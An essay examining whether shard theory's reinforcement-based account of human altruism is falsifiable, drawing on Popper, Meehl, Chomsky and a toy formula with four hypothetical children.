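# Whether shard theory's account of human altruism can be falsified

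## How shard theory explains altruism, and what it would mean to test it

Shard theory is an account of where human motives come from. It holds that people are born without most of the likes, loyalties and moral concerns they later have, and that these develop from a few simple inborn rewards, which strengthen whatever thoughts and acts led to them. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, developed most of it. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) sets it out in a series of essays on the web forum LessWrong. The series began in July 2022, and the essay on altruism followed in September.

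Pope and Turner work on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. They looked to human development because it is the only process they know of that reliably produces agents who at least sometimes care about one another. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, introduced shard theory in a 2023 episode with Pope as a perspective on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

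Altruism, meaning caring about other people even to one's own detriment, is hard for a theory of this kind to explain. It is easy to see how a reward for sugar could make a child fond of sweet drinks, but the body has no sense like taste that detects how well someone else is doing.

### What the theory assumes about the brain

The theory rests on three assumptions, all of which Pope and Turner regard as fairly mainstream. One is that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning, starts out largely random. Genes determine its large-scale layout, but the fine wiring within each region is more or less random at first, like the connection strengths of an artificial neural network before training.

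They also assume that the brain learns by self-supervised prediction. It constantly predicts what it will perceive or think next, compares the prediction with what happens, and adjusts. These predictions range from whether an edge will appear in a small patch of the visual field to whether the man across the street will turn out to be a friend. This learning needs no teacher or reward, and it gradually builds a world model, a body of learned concepts that lets a person work out where things are and what leads to what.

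The remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning. Inborn reward circuitry in the brainstem and midbrain produces a reinforcing signal on certain occasions, such as when a person tastes sugar. The signal makes the thoughts and acts that led up to it more likely to recur in similar contexts. Each such occasion is a reinforcement event, and a person's reinforcement history consists of all these events and their circumstances. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of the many thoughts and acts in the seconds before a reward are strengthened. Pope and Turner suspect that its basic inborn form is crude and that people learn better forms over time.

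Pope and Turner use "context" to mean the input that reaches a circuit from the rest of the brain, which may not match what an observer sees. Two people on the same riverbank can therefore be in different contexts. To predict what either will do, an observer has to know something about their minds as well as about the river.

Turner (2022) had already argued, in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, that a random cortex limits what evolution can do. Information inaccessibility is the claim that genes cannot locate learned concepts in the brain, because where and in what form a brain will store them is not fixed in advance. If so, genes cannot directly attach a motive to a concept such as "my family" or "helping a friend". They can still attach a reward to sensory input that arrives at a predictable place, and Turner accepts that a hard-wired detector for cute faces could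 take its input from the cells leading out of the retina.

### From apple juice to other people

Pope and Turner explain what a shard is with the example of a baby and a pouch of apple juice. Suppose that genes build a circuit that produces reward when the tongue tastes sugar and the body is hungry. When the baby sips some juice, the circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens what led to the sip. At first she learns little more than a reflex to move her arm towards a pouch in the middle of her visual field. Later, she develops a basic world model and can represent juice that is behind her. When she then turns round, sees the pouch and drinks, the reward also strengthens turning round in situations where she thinks the juice is behind her. After many such events, she has a juice-shard, which is a bundle of habits and small plans that become active when juice is around and push her decisions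 towards drinking it. More generally, a shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it.

On this account, she ends up wanting juice rather than the firing of her sugar circuit. The thoughts that led to each sip were about the pouch, not about reward, so credit assignment strengthened thoughts about the pouch. Pope and Turner infer that an adult's juice-shard would incline her to refuse a wire in the brain that set off the sugar circuit directly, because she would foresee drinking less juice afterwards. This inference matters for altruism because, if it holds, someone whose concern for children began with rewarding smiles can come to care about the children themselves.

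Shard theory explains altruism in the same way. Pope and Turner ask why people would ruin their shoes to save a drowning child in front of them but seldom spend as much on a child far away. They begin by guessing that people are born with a reward circuit that responds to a crude smile detector beneath the cortex, and with a tendency to pay attention to things with relatively large eyes, such as children's faces. Neither mechanism needs a concept of a child or of happiness, so information inaccessibility doesn't prevent either from being inborn.

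People learn the rest from experience. Suppose someone at a fair comes across a lost child, smiles at it and helps it find its parents, and the child smiles. The detector responds and the reward circuit fires. If credit assignment works well, it strengthens the decisions to smile at the child and to help, but not unrelated thoughts, such as where the car was parked. One such event changes little. Over many of them, the person's world model matters because it contains concepts for what the rewarding occasions had in common. "Making the child happy" and "looking out for the child's safety" both go reliably with smiles, and Pope and Turner expect most people to develop a part of the shard around each. The resulting child-shard pushes decisions towards the good of children, even when those decisions won't lead to a smile.

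The shard's history also determines when it is strongest. Most of the events that formed it happened face to face, so it should have the most influence when the person can see the child, less when they merely know that the child exists, and less still when they know only that some people are suffering somewhere. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short notice of the essay, explains friendship similarly. It describes a person whose reward circuitry responds to a friend's smile. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet or tell a joke, and the person becomes more inclined to spend time with the friend, particularly when the friend is nearby.

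Pope and Turner are confident that the inborn reward circuitry is simple and that a simple circuit can give rise to a motive directed at things in the world. The smile detector is one candidate for such a circuit, though they offer it only as an example and introduce it with "perhaps". It is a social candidate because the reward depends on someone else's face and not on the person's own hunger or warmth. They call their story of the baby "highly specific mechanistic speculation" and explain that they left out the hedges to save space. They also admit that they do not really understand how the brain works out the penalty when someone sends a drunken text message and later feels embarrassed, which seems to be a kind of negative reinforcement.

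### What counts as a test

Shard theory's explanation of altruism is coherent, but many coherent explanations are false. Philosophers of science have studied for about a century how to tell whether evidence could contradict an explanation of this kind, and four of their ideas recur in the dispute over shard theory.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Karl Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, made this the mark of a scientific theory. His model was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars close to the sun would look slightly out of place during an eclipse. If the photographs of 1919 had shown no shift, they would have refuted it. Popper thought that a good theory rules out certain events, and the more it rules out the better. He thought that the psychologies of Freud and Adler ruled out nothing, and he illustrated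 this with an example that involves altruism. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save it. A Freudian can explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation. An Adlerian can say that both men feel inferior and need to prove to themselves that they dare to act. Popper objected that when a theory fits every case, one more fitting case is no evidence for it. He did not conclude that Freud and Adler were wrong, and he expected much of what they had noticed to find a place one day in a testable psychology. He also held that testability comes in degrees, so the question of whether shard theory is testable may not have a yes-or-no answer.

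Hardly any theory yields a prediction without extra premises, called auxiliary assumptions, so when a prediction fails, one can blame those assumptions instead of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces this point to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who made it about physics, and to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who extended it to all knowledge. Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's mechanics, astronomers gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist, and general relativity later explained the irregularities.

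Shard theory needs many auxiliary assumptions. To predict from it how kind a particular girl will be at ten, a researcher would have to know what her reward circuitry responds to, what has happened to her, and how credit assignment worked on each occasion. Nobody has such a record for any child. Popper objected to adding an auxiliary assumption to explain one awkward fact if the assumption had no testable consequences of its own. The assumption that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus's orbit met his standard because astronomers could look for the planet, Neptune, with a telescope. The smile detector could meet it too, because researchers could look for one in newborn babies without asking what anyone gives to charity.

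Retrodiction means deriving an already known fact from a theory. Pope and Turner write that shard theory retrodicts a bias of altruism towards people nearby and towards one's own group. This bias was already well known in 2022, and philosophers have long disagreed about how much such a success is worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held in the nineteenth century that a theory cannot predict a surprising result by luck and so must be true, while John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed only the ignorant. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows the appeal of Whewell's view. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person calls a hundred tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would bet with the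 second person on the last toss, although the two lists are identical. The debate continues, and Dellsén's *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (2025) defends fitting a hypothesis to data already in hand.

John Worrall, another philosopher of science, thinks a fact strongly supports a theory, no matter when it became known, if it follows from the theory's central idea with only natural auxiliary assumptions, rather than ones tailored to the fact. His example is that planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. Copernicus's system explains this without any special assumption, because we watch from a planet that overtakes some of the others and is overtaken by the rest.

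By Worrall's rule, shard theory's retrodiction of where altruism is strong is stronger evidence for the theory than its retrodiction that altruism exists. The definition of a shard, together with the fact that people mostly help children who are in front of them, implies that concern for children is strongest face to face. But the theory implies that people are concerned about children at all only once the smile detector is added, and Pope and Turner seem to have added it because they needed something to produce that concern.

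A just-so story is an explanation built to fit a known outcome, with no independent evidence for its steps. The phrase comes from Rudyard Kipling's children's tales about how animals got their peculiar features. Stephen Jay Gould popularized it as a criticism, though he was not the first to use it that way, as *Just-So Stories*, by the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), points out. The usual target is evolutionary biology. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) attacked the habit of dividing an organism into separate traits and proposing an adaptive story for each one. But the criticism can apply to other kinds of explanation too. Pope and Turner's account relies on rewarding encounters with children rather than advantages to distant ancestors, and it is open to the same criticism until someone shows that such encounters produce concern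 for others.

### Three claims under one name

Whether shard theory's account of altruism can be falsified depends a good deal on what one counts as "shard theory". *Shard Theory: An Overview*, a summary on which Pope and Turner gave comments, describes it as a research programme about how reinforcement schedules relate to learned values, with predictions for both people and trained models. For the philosopher Imre Lakatos, a research programme has a hard core of propositions that its supporters keep, surrounded by auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust as the data come in. An observation can then count against an auxiliary hypothesis without refuting the core. Evolutionary psychologists, who have faced the charge of unfalsifiability for decades, have used a similar distinction. *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2026) answers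 the charge by examining what it takes to falsify a hypothesis and evaluating the levels of analysis in the framework from which the field derives its hypotheses. Shard theory's account of altruism also has levels, and some rule out far more possible observations than others.

Shard theory's broadest claim is that the brain learns by reinforcement. This claim is falsifiable, and if it were false, the rest of the theory would fail too. But someone who believes in elaborate inborn social instincts can easily accept it, so evidence for it barely favours shard theory over the alternatives.

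A more distinctive claim is that people's values come mostly from their reinforcement history, while genes supply simple reward circuitry and the general set-up of the learning system. Pope and Turner thus disagree with anyone who thinks that evolution wrote a large and intricate set of drives into the genome. It would be evidence against their claim if a complex value appeared reliably in people whose lives had contained nothing that could reinforce it. It is less clear how strong that evidence would be, because "mostly" leaves room for exceptions and it is hard to show that a life contained no suitable reinforcement.

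The narrowest claim, and the one that rules out the most, is that altruism grew out of the particular history described above, in which smiles supply the reward, large eyes attract attention, and credit assignment strengthens acts of help. It implies, for instance, that a person who has never seen a smile lacks the reward from which concern for children is supposed to grow. Turner cites people blind from birth to argue against a different proposal, an inborn circuit that looks for the concept of a person at a fixed place in the brain. Their brains' functional areas are arranged very differently, so such a circuit would look in the wrong place. He concludes that it cannot be what makes people care about others. The same reasoning counts against the smile detector, if the detector works by sight. Pope and Turner could reply that laughter or a warm voice does for a blind child what a smile does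 for a sighted one. That auxiliary assumption is reasonable, and researchers could test it separately. If it failed, though, they could propose another simple reward, and the claim that values come mostly from reinforcement history would be unaffected.

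## The charge that the story fits any outcome

If research ruled out the smile detector, Pope and Turner could put another simple reward in its place. Critics see this as one of several gaps in the account, and they charge that together the gaps let it fit any child, however the child turns out. Whether a girl grows up kind or cruel, one can say that smiles rewarded that trait.

### What the account leaves open

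One can't derive anything about a child's motives from shard theory without knowing which events reward her. Pope and Turner propose the smile detector only as an example. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has said he is withholding judgement until somebody states exactly what the rewards are. If smiles are the reward, a child should learn to please people, especially people who smile easily. If the reward comes when someone stops crying, she should learn to comfort people in distress, or to walk away from them, since that also ends the noise.

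Even with the rewards settled, one would still need an enormous record of the child's reinforcement history. At twenty small social rewards a day, a ten-year-old has been through about 73,000 reinforcement events. The record would also have to cover what she was thinking each time, which video wouldn't capture, because reward strengthens thoughts as well as acts. In a December 2022 summary of shard theory, the AI alignment researcher Lawrence Chan lists the thesis that an agent's final values depend heavily on the path it took to them. If so, leaving a few early events out of the record could change the prediction. And without any record, a theorist who already knows how the girl turned out can look for suitable events and will almost certainly find some, since every childhood includes smiles that followed a kindness and laughter that followed a prank.

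The account also needs a measure of similarity, because a shard is most active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. Pope and Turner give no rule for which likenesses count. A child drowning in a river resembles the lost child at the fair in being small, alone and in trouble, but nobody at the river is smiling, and helping will ruin a pair of shoes. One can therefore cite the likenesses if a man who was kind at the fair wades in, or the differences if he walks on. Pope and Turner's definition of context makes this harder to check, because it allows two people on one riverbank to be in different contexts, and at present an observer has little besides their behavior from which to infer those contexts.

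Credit assignment also lets the account fit different outcomes. By the time the lost child smiles, the adult has decided to help, made a joke, noticed that people were watching and felt relieved that the search was over. The reward could strengthen any of these. Pope and Turner describe what happens if credit assignment works well, but they have no rule for when it goes wrong. If the adult later gives generously in public but never in private, one can conclude that the reward strengthened his attention to being watched. If he does give in private, one can conclude that it strengthened helping.

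A strong child-shard would not settle what someone does, because other shards are active too. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans. The juice-shard raises the chance of plans that lead to juice, the child-shard raises the chance of plans that are good for children, and the brain combines these bids into one plan. Chan points out that shard theory does not specify the form of the bids, the weight of each shard or how the bids add up to an action. If a man with every reason to have a child-shard lets a child drown, one can always say that another shard, such as one for keeping his clothes dry, outbid it.

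Stories of this kind are easy to produce. When a reader of the essay asked on LessWrong how simple rewards could lead to romantic jealousy, the respondent admitted not knowing, then sketched two possible histories. People might pick up jealousy from their culture, or they might have had bad experiences of ending up alone when someone's attention strayed. Both are plausible, and a third history could explain a person who never feels jealous.

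The critics conclude that anyone who already knows an outcome can derive it from the account, whatever the outcome is. The theory's proponents partly agree, since they grant that the account does not rule out many values.

### One smile detector and four children

Pope and Turner give no equation for the strength of a shard. The following formula is an illustration and no part of shard theory, and it leaves out most of what they describe, including the competition between shards. But it shows where the freedom lies:

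A(c) = Σ rᵢ × k(c, cᵢ)

Here A(c) is a child's tendency to help in situation c, and the sum runs over all past events i. rᵢ is the reward from event i that credit assignment gave to helping, and k(c, cᵢ) is the similarity between c and the situation of that event, cᵢ, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for no difference. The child tends to help if A is positive, is indifferent if it is zero, and tends to hurt if it is negative, so a reward that strengthened an unkind act counts as negative.

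Suppose four children have the same inborn smile detector, which produces one unit of reward for each smile. Each child has been through ten events with a friend, all of which ended in a smile.

Ada shared her toys ten times, her friend smiled, and credit assignment gave the whole reward to sharing. Her tendency to help a friend is therefore 10 × 1 × 1 = 10. Strangers seem to her a lot like friends, with a similarity of 0.8, so her tendency to help a stranger is 10 × 1 × 0.8 = 8. Ben has the same history, but strangers seem to him very different from friends, with a similarity of 0.1, so he scores 10 for friends and 1 for strangers. Cleo also shared her toys ten times, but she pulled a funny face each time, and credit assignment strengthened the face-pulling instead of helping, so she scores 0 for everyone. Dan teased his friend while some older boys looked on and smiled. A smile detector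 responds to their smiles as it would to the friend's, so the reward strengthened teasing.

| Child | What led to the ten smiles | r for each event | k between stranger and friend | A for a friend | A for a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, kind to all | sharing | 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Ben, kind only to friends | sharing | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Cleo, indifferent | sharing, but the credit went to a funny face | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
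| Dan, cruel | teasing in front of older boys | −1 | 0.8 | −10 | −8 |

Ada differs from Ben only in the similarity, from Cleo only in credit assignment, and from Dan in what happened to him. Any one of these differences is thus enough to turn one kind of child into another, without any change to the smile detector. A theorist who may also change the detector has even more freedom.

One can even work backwards from a chosen outcome to a reward history that produces it. Suppose a boy is kind to friends and cruel to strangers, with scores of 10 and −10, and the similarity between friends and strangers is 0.5. If F is his total reward from events with friends and S is his total from events with strangers, the formula requires F + 0.5 × S = 10 and 0.5 × F + S = −10, so F = 20 and S = −20. He must have earned twenty smiles by being kind to friends and twenty by being unkind to strangers, and nobody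 kept a record that could contradict this. The method also works for longer lists of situations, because each situation adds one equation and one unknown reward. It fails only if the similarities make some equations redundant.

The formula does rule out helping when reward has never strengthened it in any situation at all like the present one, because A is then zero. But seeing the child help anyway could refute the account only if researchers could show that the child had had no such rewards.

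### Why a good fit is weak evidence

An account that fits every outcome may still be true, but the evidence will favour a rival that gave the actual outcome a higher probability. Suppose that shard theory gives each of the four kinds of child a probability of 0.25, while a rival theory of inborn sympathy gives 0.7 to the child who is kind to all and 0.1 to each of the others. If the child turns out kind to all, the evidence favours the rival by a factor of 0.7 / 0.25 = 2.8. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now give the rival a probability of about 74 per cent. If the child turns out cruel instead, the evidence favours shard theory by a factor of 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5.

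The gap widens with more children. If seven out of ten children are kind to everyone and each of the other three outcomes occurs once, the evidence favours the rival by a factor of about 86, even though shard theory explains all ten cases. This calculation assumes that the children are independent cases.

The figure of 0.25 may be unfair to Pope and Turner, who expect most people to come to care about children. But nobody has derived a probability from the theory's assumptions. If Pope and Turner expect most people to be kind because they already know that most people are, that kindness cannot also be evidence for their account.

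Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), made a similar point about quantitative theories in psychology that have free parameters, numbers a theorist may adjust until the theory matches the data. The r and k in the formula for the four children are free parameters. Roberts and Pashler argued that a close match is not enough reason to believe a theory. A reader also needs to know how many outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and how likely other outcomes were in the first place. For shard theory's account of altruism, the first of these is in dispute. The data are also imprecise, because "most people are fairly kind" is compatible with a great many theories.

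In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler also defended their historical claim that they knew of no enduring theory initially supported by good fits alone. Rodgers and Rowe had offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's work. Roberts and Pashler answered that Kepler's work was good practice, because it was clear how his theory constrained the outcomes and therefore how the data might have contradicted it. They found flaws in the three examples from psychology.

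Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, calls a test strong if the theory might plausibly have failed it. A theory's prior predictive is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes before anyone has fitted it to the data. The rival theory's 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 are a prior predictive. The critics complain that shard theory has none of its own for altruism, and that the 0.25s are only a guess made on its behalf.

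A failed prediction would also be hard to interpret, because an auxiliary assumption could be wrong instead of the theory. In *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues give the example of a theory that coffee makes people alert. If people played a game worse after coffee because it made some of them jittery, many would blame the game as a poor measure of alertness, and they could measure alertness another way. If shard theory wrongly predicted that a child would be kind, its defenders could blame the supposed reward, the history, the measure of similarity, credit assignment or a competing shard. Researchers cannot yet measure most of these separately in a growing child.

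### A theory or a language

Some readers have doubted that there is a theory to test yet. Jacy Reese Anthis, a social scientist and co-founder of the Sentience Institute, wrote in 2022 that he found the details of several shard theory essays interesting but could not quite see the big picture. He was used to theories being falsifiable generalizations of data, which a scientific paper can usually state near the beginning in a few sentences, an equation or a diagram. He divided the shard theory project into a hunch, a question about how brains acquire their values, a theory that would answer that question, and an insight that people might apply to AI. In his view, the theory itself was at a very early stage, and most of the work so far had gone into developing a language in which someone might later state it.

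Anthis compared this language to Donald Rubin's potential outcomes and Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, two tools for reasoning about causes. Neither tool implies anything about whether smoking causes cancer, but researchers can use them to state such a claim clearly enough to test it. The comparison is partly a compliment, since both tools have been very useful. It also means that the existence of altruism cannot confirm shard theory, just as a cancer statistic cannot confirm a way of drawing diagrams. Anthis added that replacing "shard" with "value" throughout the essay on human values would lose very little of the meaning.

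Chan, who had discussed the theory with Turner, found that it did not define a shard very precisely and gave no procedure for picking out the shards from a description of an agent. He was unsure how he would identify one in a neural network or even in himself. He sympathized with many of the intuitions behind the theory, praised its ambition, and recommended that its proponents work out a formal version, even a toy one.

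The gaps are harder to close because "shard" has no precise definition. Applying Pope and Turner's looser definition to a particular child requires her reinforcement history and a measure of similarity. Two researchers who disagreed about whether she had a child-shard would have no agreed way to find out.

Shard theory isn't unusual in this. Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019), in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, argue that the logical link between psychological theories and their tests is often weak, and that this is one reason so many published findings fail to replicate. They distinguish research that tests a theory from discovery-oriented research, in which the theory does not strongly imply any hypothesis that could test it, and only suggests where to look for supporting effects. Pope and Turner's essay fits this description fairly well. It gives researchers a reason to look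 for cases in which people are kinder in situations like those in which they were rewarded before, but one search that found nothing would be only weak evidence against the theory.

### Chomsky and Meehl on reinforcement

Psychologists had a similar argument in the middle of the twentieth century. B. F. Skinner had studied rats that learned to press a bar because each press released a food pellet. In *Verbal Behavior*, he tried to explain human speech by the same principle. The linguist Noam Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, accepted that "reinforcement" had a reasonably clear meaning in the bar-pressing experiments, but objected that Skinner applied the word to almost anything outside them. In Skinner's book, a child who imitates the sound of an aeroplane reinforces himself automatically, and a writer gets reinforcement from readers who may live centuries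 later. Chomsky found from such examples that the reinforcing event need not reach the person or even exist, as long as the person imagines it or hopes for it. He concluded that the word had "a purely ritual function", and that saying Y reinforces X had become another way of saying X wants or likes Y.

Chomsky made the same complaint about the stimuli that were supposed to control speech. Skinner held that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. If she had said instead that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, Skinner would have had to name some other property. Chomsky argued that we therefore identify the stimulus only when we hear the response.

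Experiments in which animals learned without food or any other obvious reward didn't settle the matter either. Once food was placed in a maze, rats that had already explored it without food made markedly fewer errors than rats that had not. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was a 30-second look out of a window. Some theorists responded by adding a drive to explore. Others could suppose that the animals had acquired a suitable drive earlier in life, but Chomsky objected that the only evidence for such a drive was the learning itself. In a note, he imagined a child who watches an adult use a comb and then tries to comb his own hair. One can say that the child finds this reinforcing, but one can say the same about any act, because every act is accompanied by something that one may call reinforcement.

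Only part of this applies to shard theory. Skinner tried to explain behaviour without describing what goes on inside the head, but Pope and Turner do describe it. They take reward to be a signal from particular brain systems, which puts them in a better position than Skinner because a neuroscientist could in principle detect that signal without waiting to see what it strengthens. They are no better off on similarity. Chomsky complained that superficial accounts of language learning left almost everything of interest to a step called generalization. Shard theory needs such a step to get from rewarding encounters with a few smiling children to a concern for children in general, and the k in the formula labels that step without explaining it. Pope and Turner also grant that people learn values by imitation, but their essay leaves imitation for later, so it does not yet account for the child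 with the comb.

Nine years before Chomsky's review, the psychologist Paul Meehl showed in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950) how a theory of reinforcement can escape the charge. Edward Thorndike's law of effect holds that an act becomes more likely if something satisfying follows it. Leo Postman, another psychologist, had objected that experimenters usually found out what was satisfying only by seeing which acts became more likely, which on a hostile reading makes the law circular.

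Meehl asked readers to imagine a Martian who has never felt a need watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first, the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it almost always turns right. Each right turn brings it nearer to a green wall, the North Pole, a dynamo on the other side of the campus and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one by one and finds that only the seeds make a difference, and that their effect depends mostly on how long ago the rat last ate. So far, his finding covers only one act in one maze, but he then discovers that the seeds also strengthen chain-pulling, lever-pressing and marble-rolling.

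After similar results with other reinforcers, the Martian can generalize that anything that strengthens one act a species can learn will strengthen all the others it can learn. Meehl called this the Weak Law of Effect. It would be false if the seeds strengthened right turns but not lever-pressing, even though other experiments had shown that rats can learn to press levers. His Strong Law of Effect is the bolder claim that learning never makes an act more likely unless a reinforcer of this general kind is at work. A case of learning without such a reinforcer would be evidence against it, as would a case where the reinforcer was present but the animal would have learned just as well without it. Once experiments have shown what seeds do, using them to explain a rat's behavior is no more circular than using the tuberculosis bacillus to explain a patient's symptoms.

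Meehl allowed exceptions if one could check them separately. His example was training a cat to carry liver across the room and leave it in a box for a food reward. If the cat is hungry enough, the training will almost certainly fail. This would not count against the law, because a stronger response that one can observe independently, eating the liver, gets in the way. Shard theory could excuse a failure to help in the same way, but only if researchers detected the competing shard before they knew whether the person had helped.

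### The standard for judging the evidence

To apply Meehl's repair to altruism, researchers should identify a reward in one setting, keep that identification fixed, and predict what the reward will do in another setting where the prediction could fail. For smiles, they might first show that babies repeat a neutral act, such as turning the head, when a smile follows it. The counterpart of Meehl's Weak Law would be that smiles also strengthen helping. The counterpart of his Strong Law would be that concern for others never develops without smiles or another reward identified in the same way. Shard theory needs something close to the strong claim, because people who believe in inborn sympathy can easily accept the weak one.

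Such an experiment would have to vary the child's history by comparing children whose past acts of help led to different amounts of reward. Withholding smiles on the day of the test would not be enough, because a child-shard, once formed, should push decisions towards helping even when no smile will follow.

The same standard applies to similarity. Suppose a researcher measured how readily Ben carries other habits, such as a greeting or a game, from friends to strangers, and estimated a similarity of 0.8. Ben has ten rewarded events on record, so the formula predicts a score of 8 for strangers, and his actual score of 1 contradicts it. A defender could reply that similarity works differently for helping than for games, but that would be a new auxiliary assumption and would need its own test.

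A successful prediction should also count for more when rival theories predicted something else. For instance, people give more readily to someone in front of them than to a distant stranger, but this supports shard theory only to the extent that shard theory makes it more likely than a theory of inborn sympathy does.

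## How proponents have answered the charge

Pope and Turner expected the charge and tried to answer it in their 2022 essay. They first used reinforcement to explain some familiar habits, such as Turner's tendency to make plans with friends when he is already with them. They then applied the same method to a false claim, that people become timid near tall sunflowers. They looked for past events that could have strengthened such timidity and found none. They concluded that shard theory does not explain everything, because shards grow only from earlier reinforcement events and thoughts.

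### Sunflowers and chihuahuas

One reader on LessWrong doubted that shard theory fails to explain sunflower timidity. The reader wrote that sunflowers resemble many other things in a person's past, such as calm countryside, flowers in films and places that have nothing to do with school or work. When someone asked how such a history would make anyone timid, the reader suggested that it could produce timidity about nature in general, which sunflowers strongly symbolize.

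That story is weak, but a better one is easy to invent. Small children live among much taller adults, who often reward them for being quiet and obedient. A tall sunflower also towers over a child and has something like a face at the top. If surveys had found that people are timid near sunflowers, a theorist could have said that sunflowers activate a shard that formed around adults. This explanation only requires sunflowers and adults to count as similar, and shard theory has no rule of similarity that would forbid it.

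Pope and Turner also knew that the claim was false before they looked for a history behind it, which would have made the search easier to give up. The example does not distinguish shard theory from its rivals either. A theory of elaborate inborn social instincts gives no reason to expect sunflower timidity, so the absence of such timidity favours neither theory.

The example would become a test if someone established the relevant history independently. Suppose the parents in one village keep bees and praise their children for standing still among the sunflowers, while parents in the next village grow the same flowers and let their children run about. A researcher who recorded this before seeing how the children behaved as adults could predict that those from the first village would hesitate more among sunflowers. If the two groups behaved alike, the theory's defenders could not explain the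 result by inventing a different childhood.

Turner gave a better example in a comment on an overview of the theory. He wrote that experiments show an authoritative man in a laboratory coat can get people to obey cruel orders, whereas nobody gets this result with a dog or a bright blue painting. He seems to have meant Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers gave another person what they believed were electric shocks. Turner's explanation is that the man in the coat strongly activates shards for deferring to people and staying on good terms with them, because reward strengthened those shards most in similar situations. If shard theory is true, it would be surprising for normal people to become especially deferential around chihuahuas. Turner granted that readers might find this obvious but insisted that the difference between doctors and small dogs still needs an explanation.

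This is an improvement on the sunflowers because anyone could have roughly described the relevant history before Milgram ran his experiments. Nearly every child has been praised for obeying parents, teachers and doctors, and hardly any for obeying a chihuahua. But a rival theory can explain the same difference. If people evolved in groups with leaders, they may have an inborn tendency to defer to high-ranking members of their own species, which wouldn't extend to a chihuahua. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to study people with unusual histories, such as adults whose obedience as children mostly went unrewarded. Shard theory implies that these adults would be less likely than others to obey the man in the coat, while a strong theory of inborn deference implies that they would be nearly as likely to.

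Turner added that if people have "weird values", something they learned during their lives must explain why the values are weird in that particular way. This weakens his reply. Suppose a woman does defer to chihuahuas. A shard theorist would look into her past and might find a grandmother who scolded her for disturbing the dog, which could well be the true explanation. But if they found nothing, they could say that the event had happened and everyone had forgotten it. The claim that such an event must exist can be falsified only if the theorist says beforehand where to look and when to give up.

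The reader who raised the sunflower objection also thought the theory left too little room for thinking. If vandals destroyed your friend's paintings, you would be angry simply because you understood what had happened, even if nothing like it had ever happened to you. Pope and Turner can answer that shards respond to situations as the person's world model represents them. Once an adult understands that the ruined paintings hurt her friend, a shard that formed around the friend's happiness can take effect. This answer makes shard theory more plausible, but it relies on the same definition of context that makes similarity hard to check.

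### Attacking the assumptions

Another reader of the 2022 essay asked for falsifiable predictions that an experiment could test, for instance on moral decisions. A proponent replied that the best way to falsify the theory is through its assumptions. Showing that the brain does not do reinforcement learning would be enough to discount the essay's reasoning. The proponent added that shards would probably not explain most of human values if "evolved modularity" were broadly true, that is, if the mind consisted largely of specialized systems that natural selection shaped for particular tasks, such as choosing a mate or spotting a cheat.

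Some possible findings would refute shard theory, so the charge that nothing could count against it is false as it stands. But the assumption about reinforcement learning is unlikely to be overturned, since hardly anyone in this dispute denies that the brain does some. The assumption about modularity is more contentious and vaguer. One of the essay's two main writers accepted a reader's paraphrase of their position, that values come from a simple, general learning algorithm plus a number of "evolutionary nudges" towards such things as friendship, eating when hungry and avoiding what is disgusting. He contrasted this with the view that genes determine a substantial part of human values in a complicated way. The two views are hard to separate, since a psychologist who believes in an evolved module for friendship might happily call it a nudge. The disagreement would be easier to test if Pope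 and Turner said how many separate social rewards they allow and how elaborate each may be.

The same writer has said that shards could form without a largely random cortex, although he thinks such a cortex is an important part of how people work. The story of the lost child and the smile could therefore still hold if evidence counted against a random cortex. Such evidence would do more to weaken the case against rival theories, because that case relies on information inaccessibility.

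Testing the assumptions also works better in one direction than in the other. Let A stand for the assumptions and S for the whole account of altruism, which includes them. Then

P(S) = P(A) × P(S given A).

If the assumptions are false, so is the account of altruism. But suppose someone gives the assumptions a probability of 0.8, and gives the account a probability of 0.1 if the assumptions are true. The account then has a probability of 0.08, which would rise only to 0.1 if neuroscientists proved the assumptions. Most of the uncertainty is about whether rewards such as smiles turn into concern for other people, and the assumptions don't settle that.

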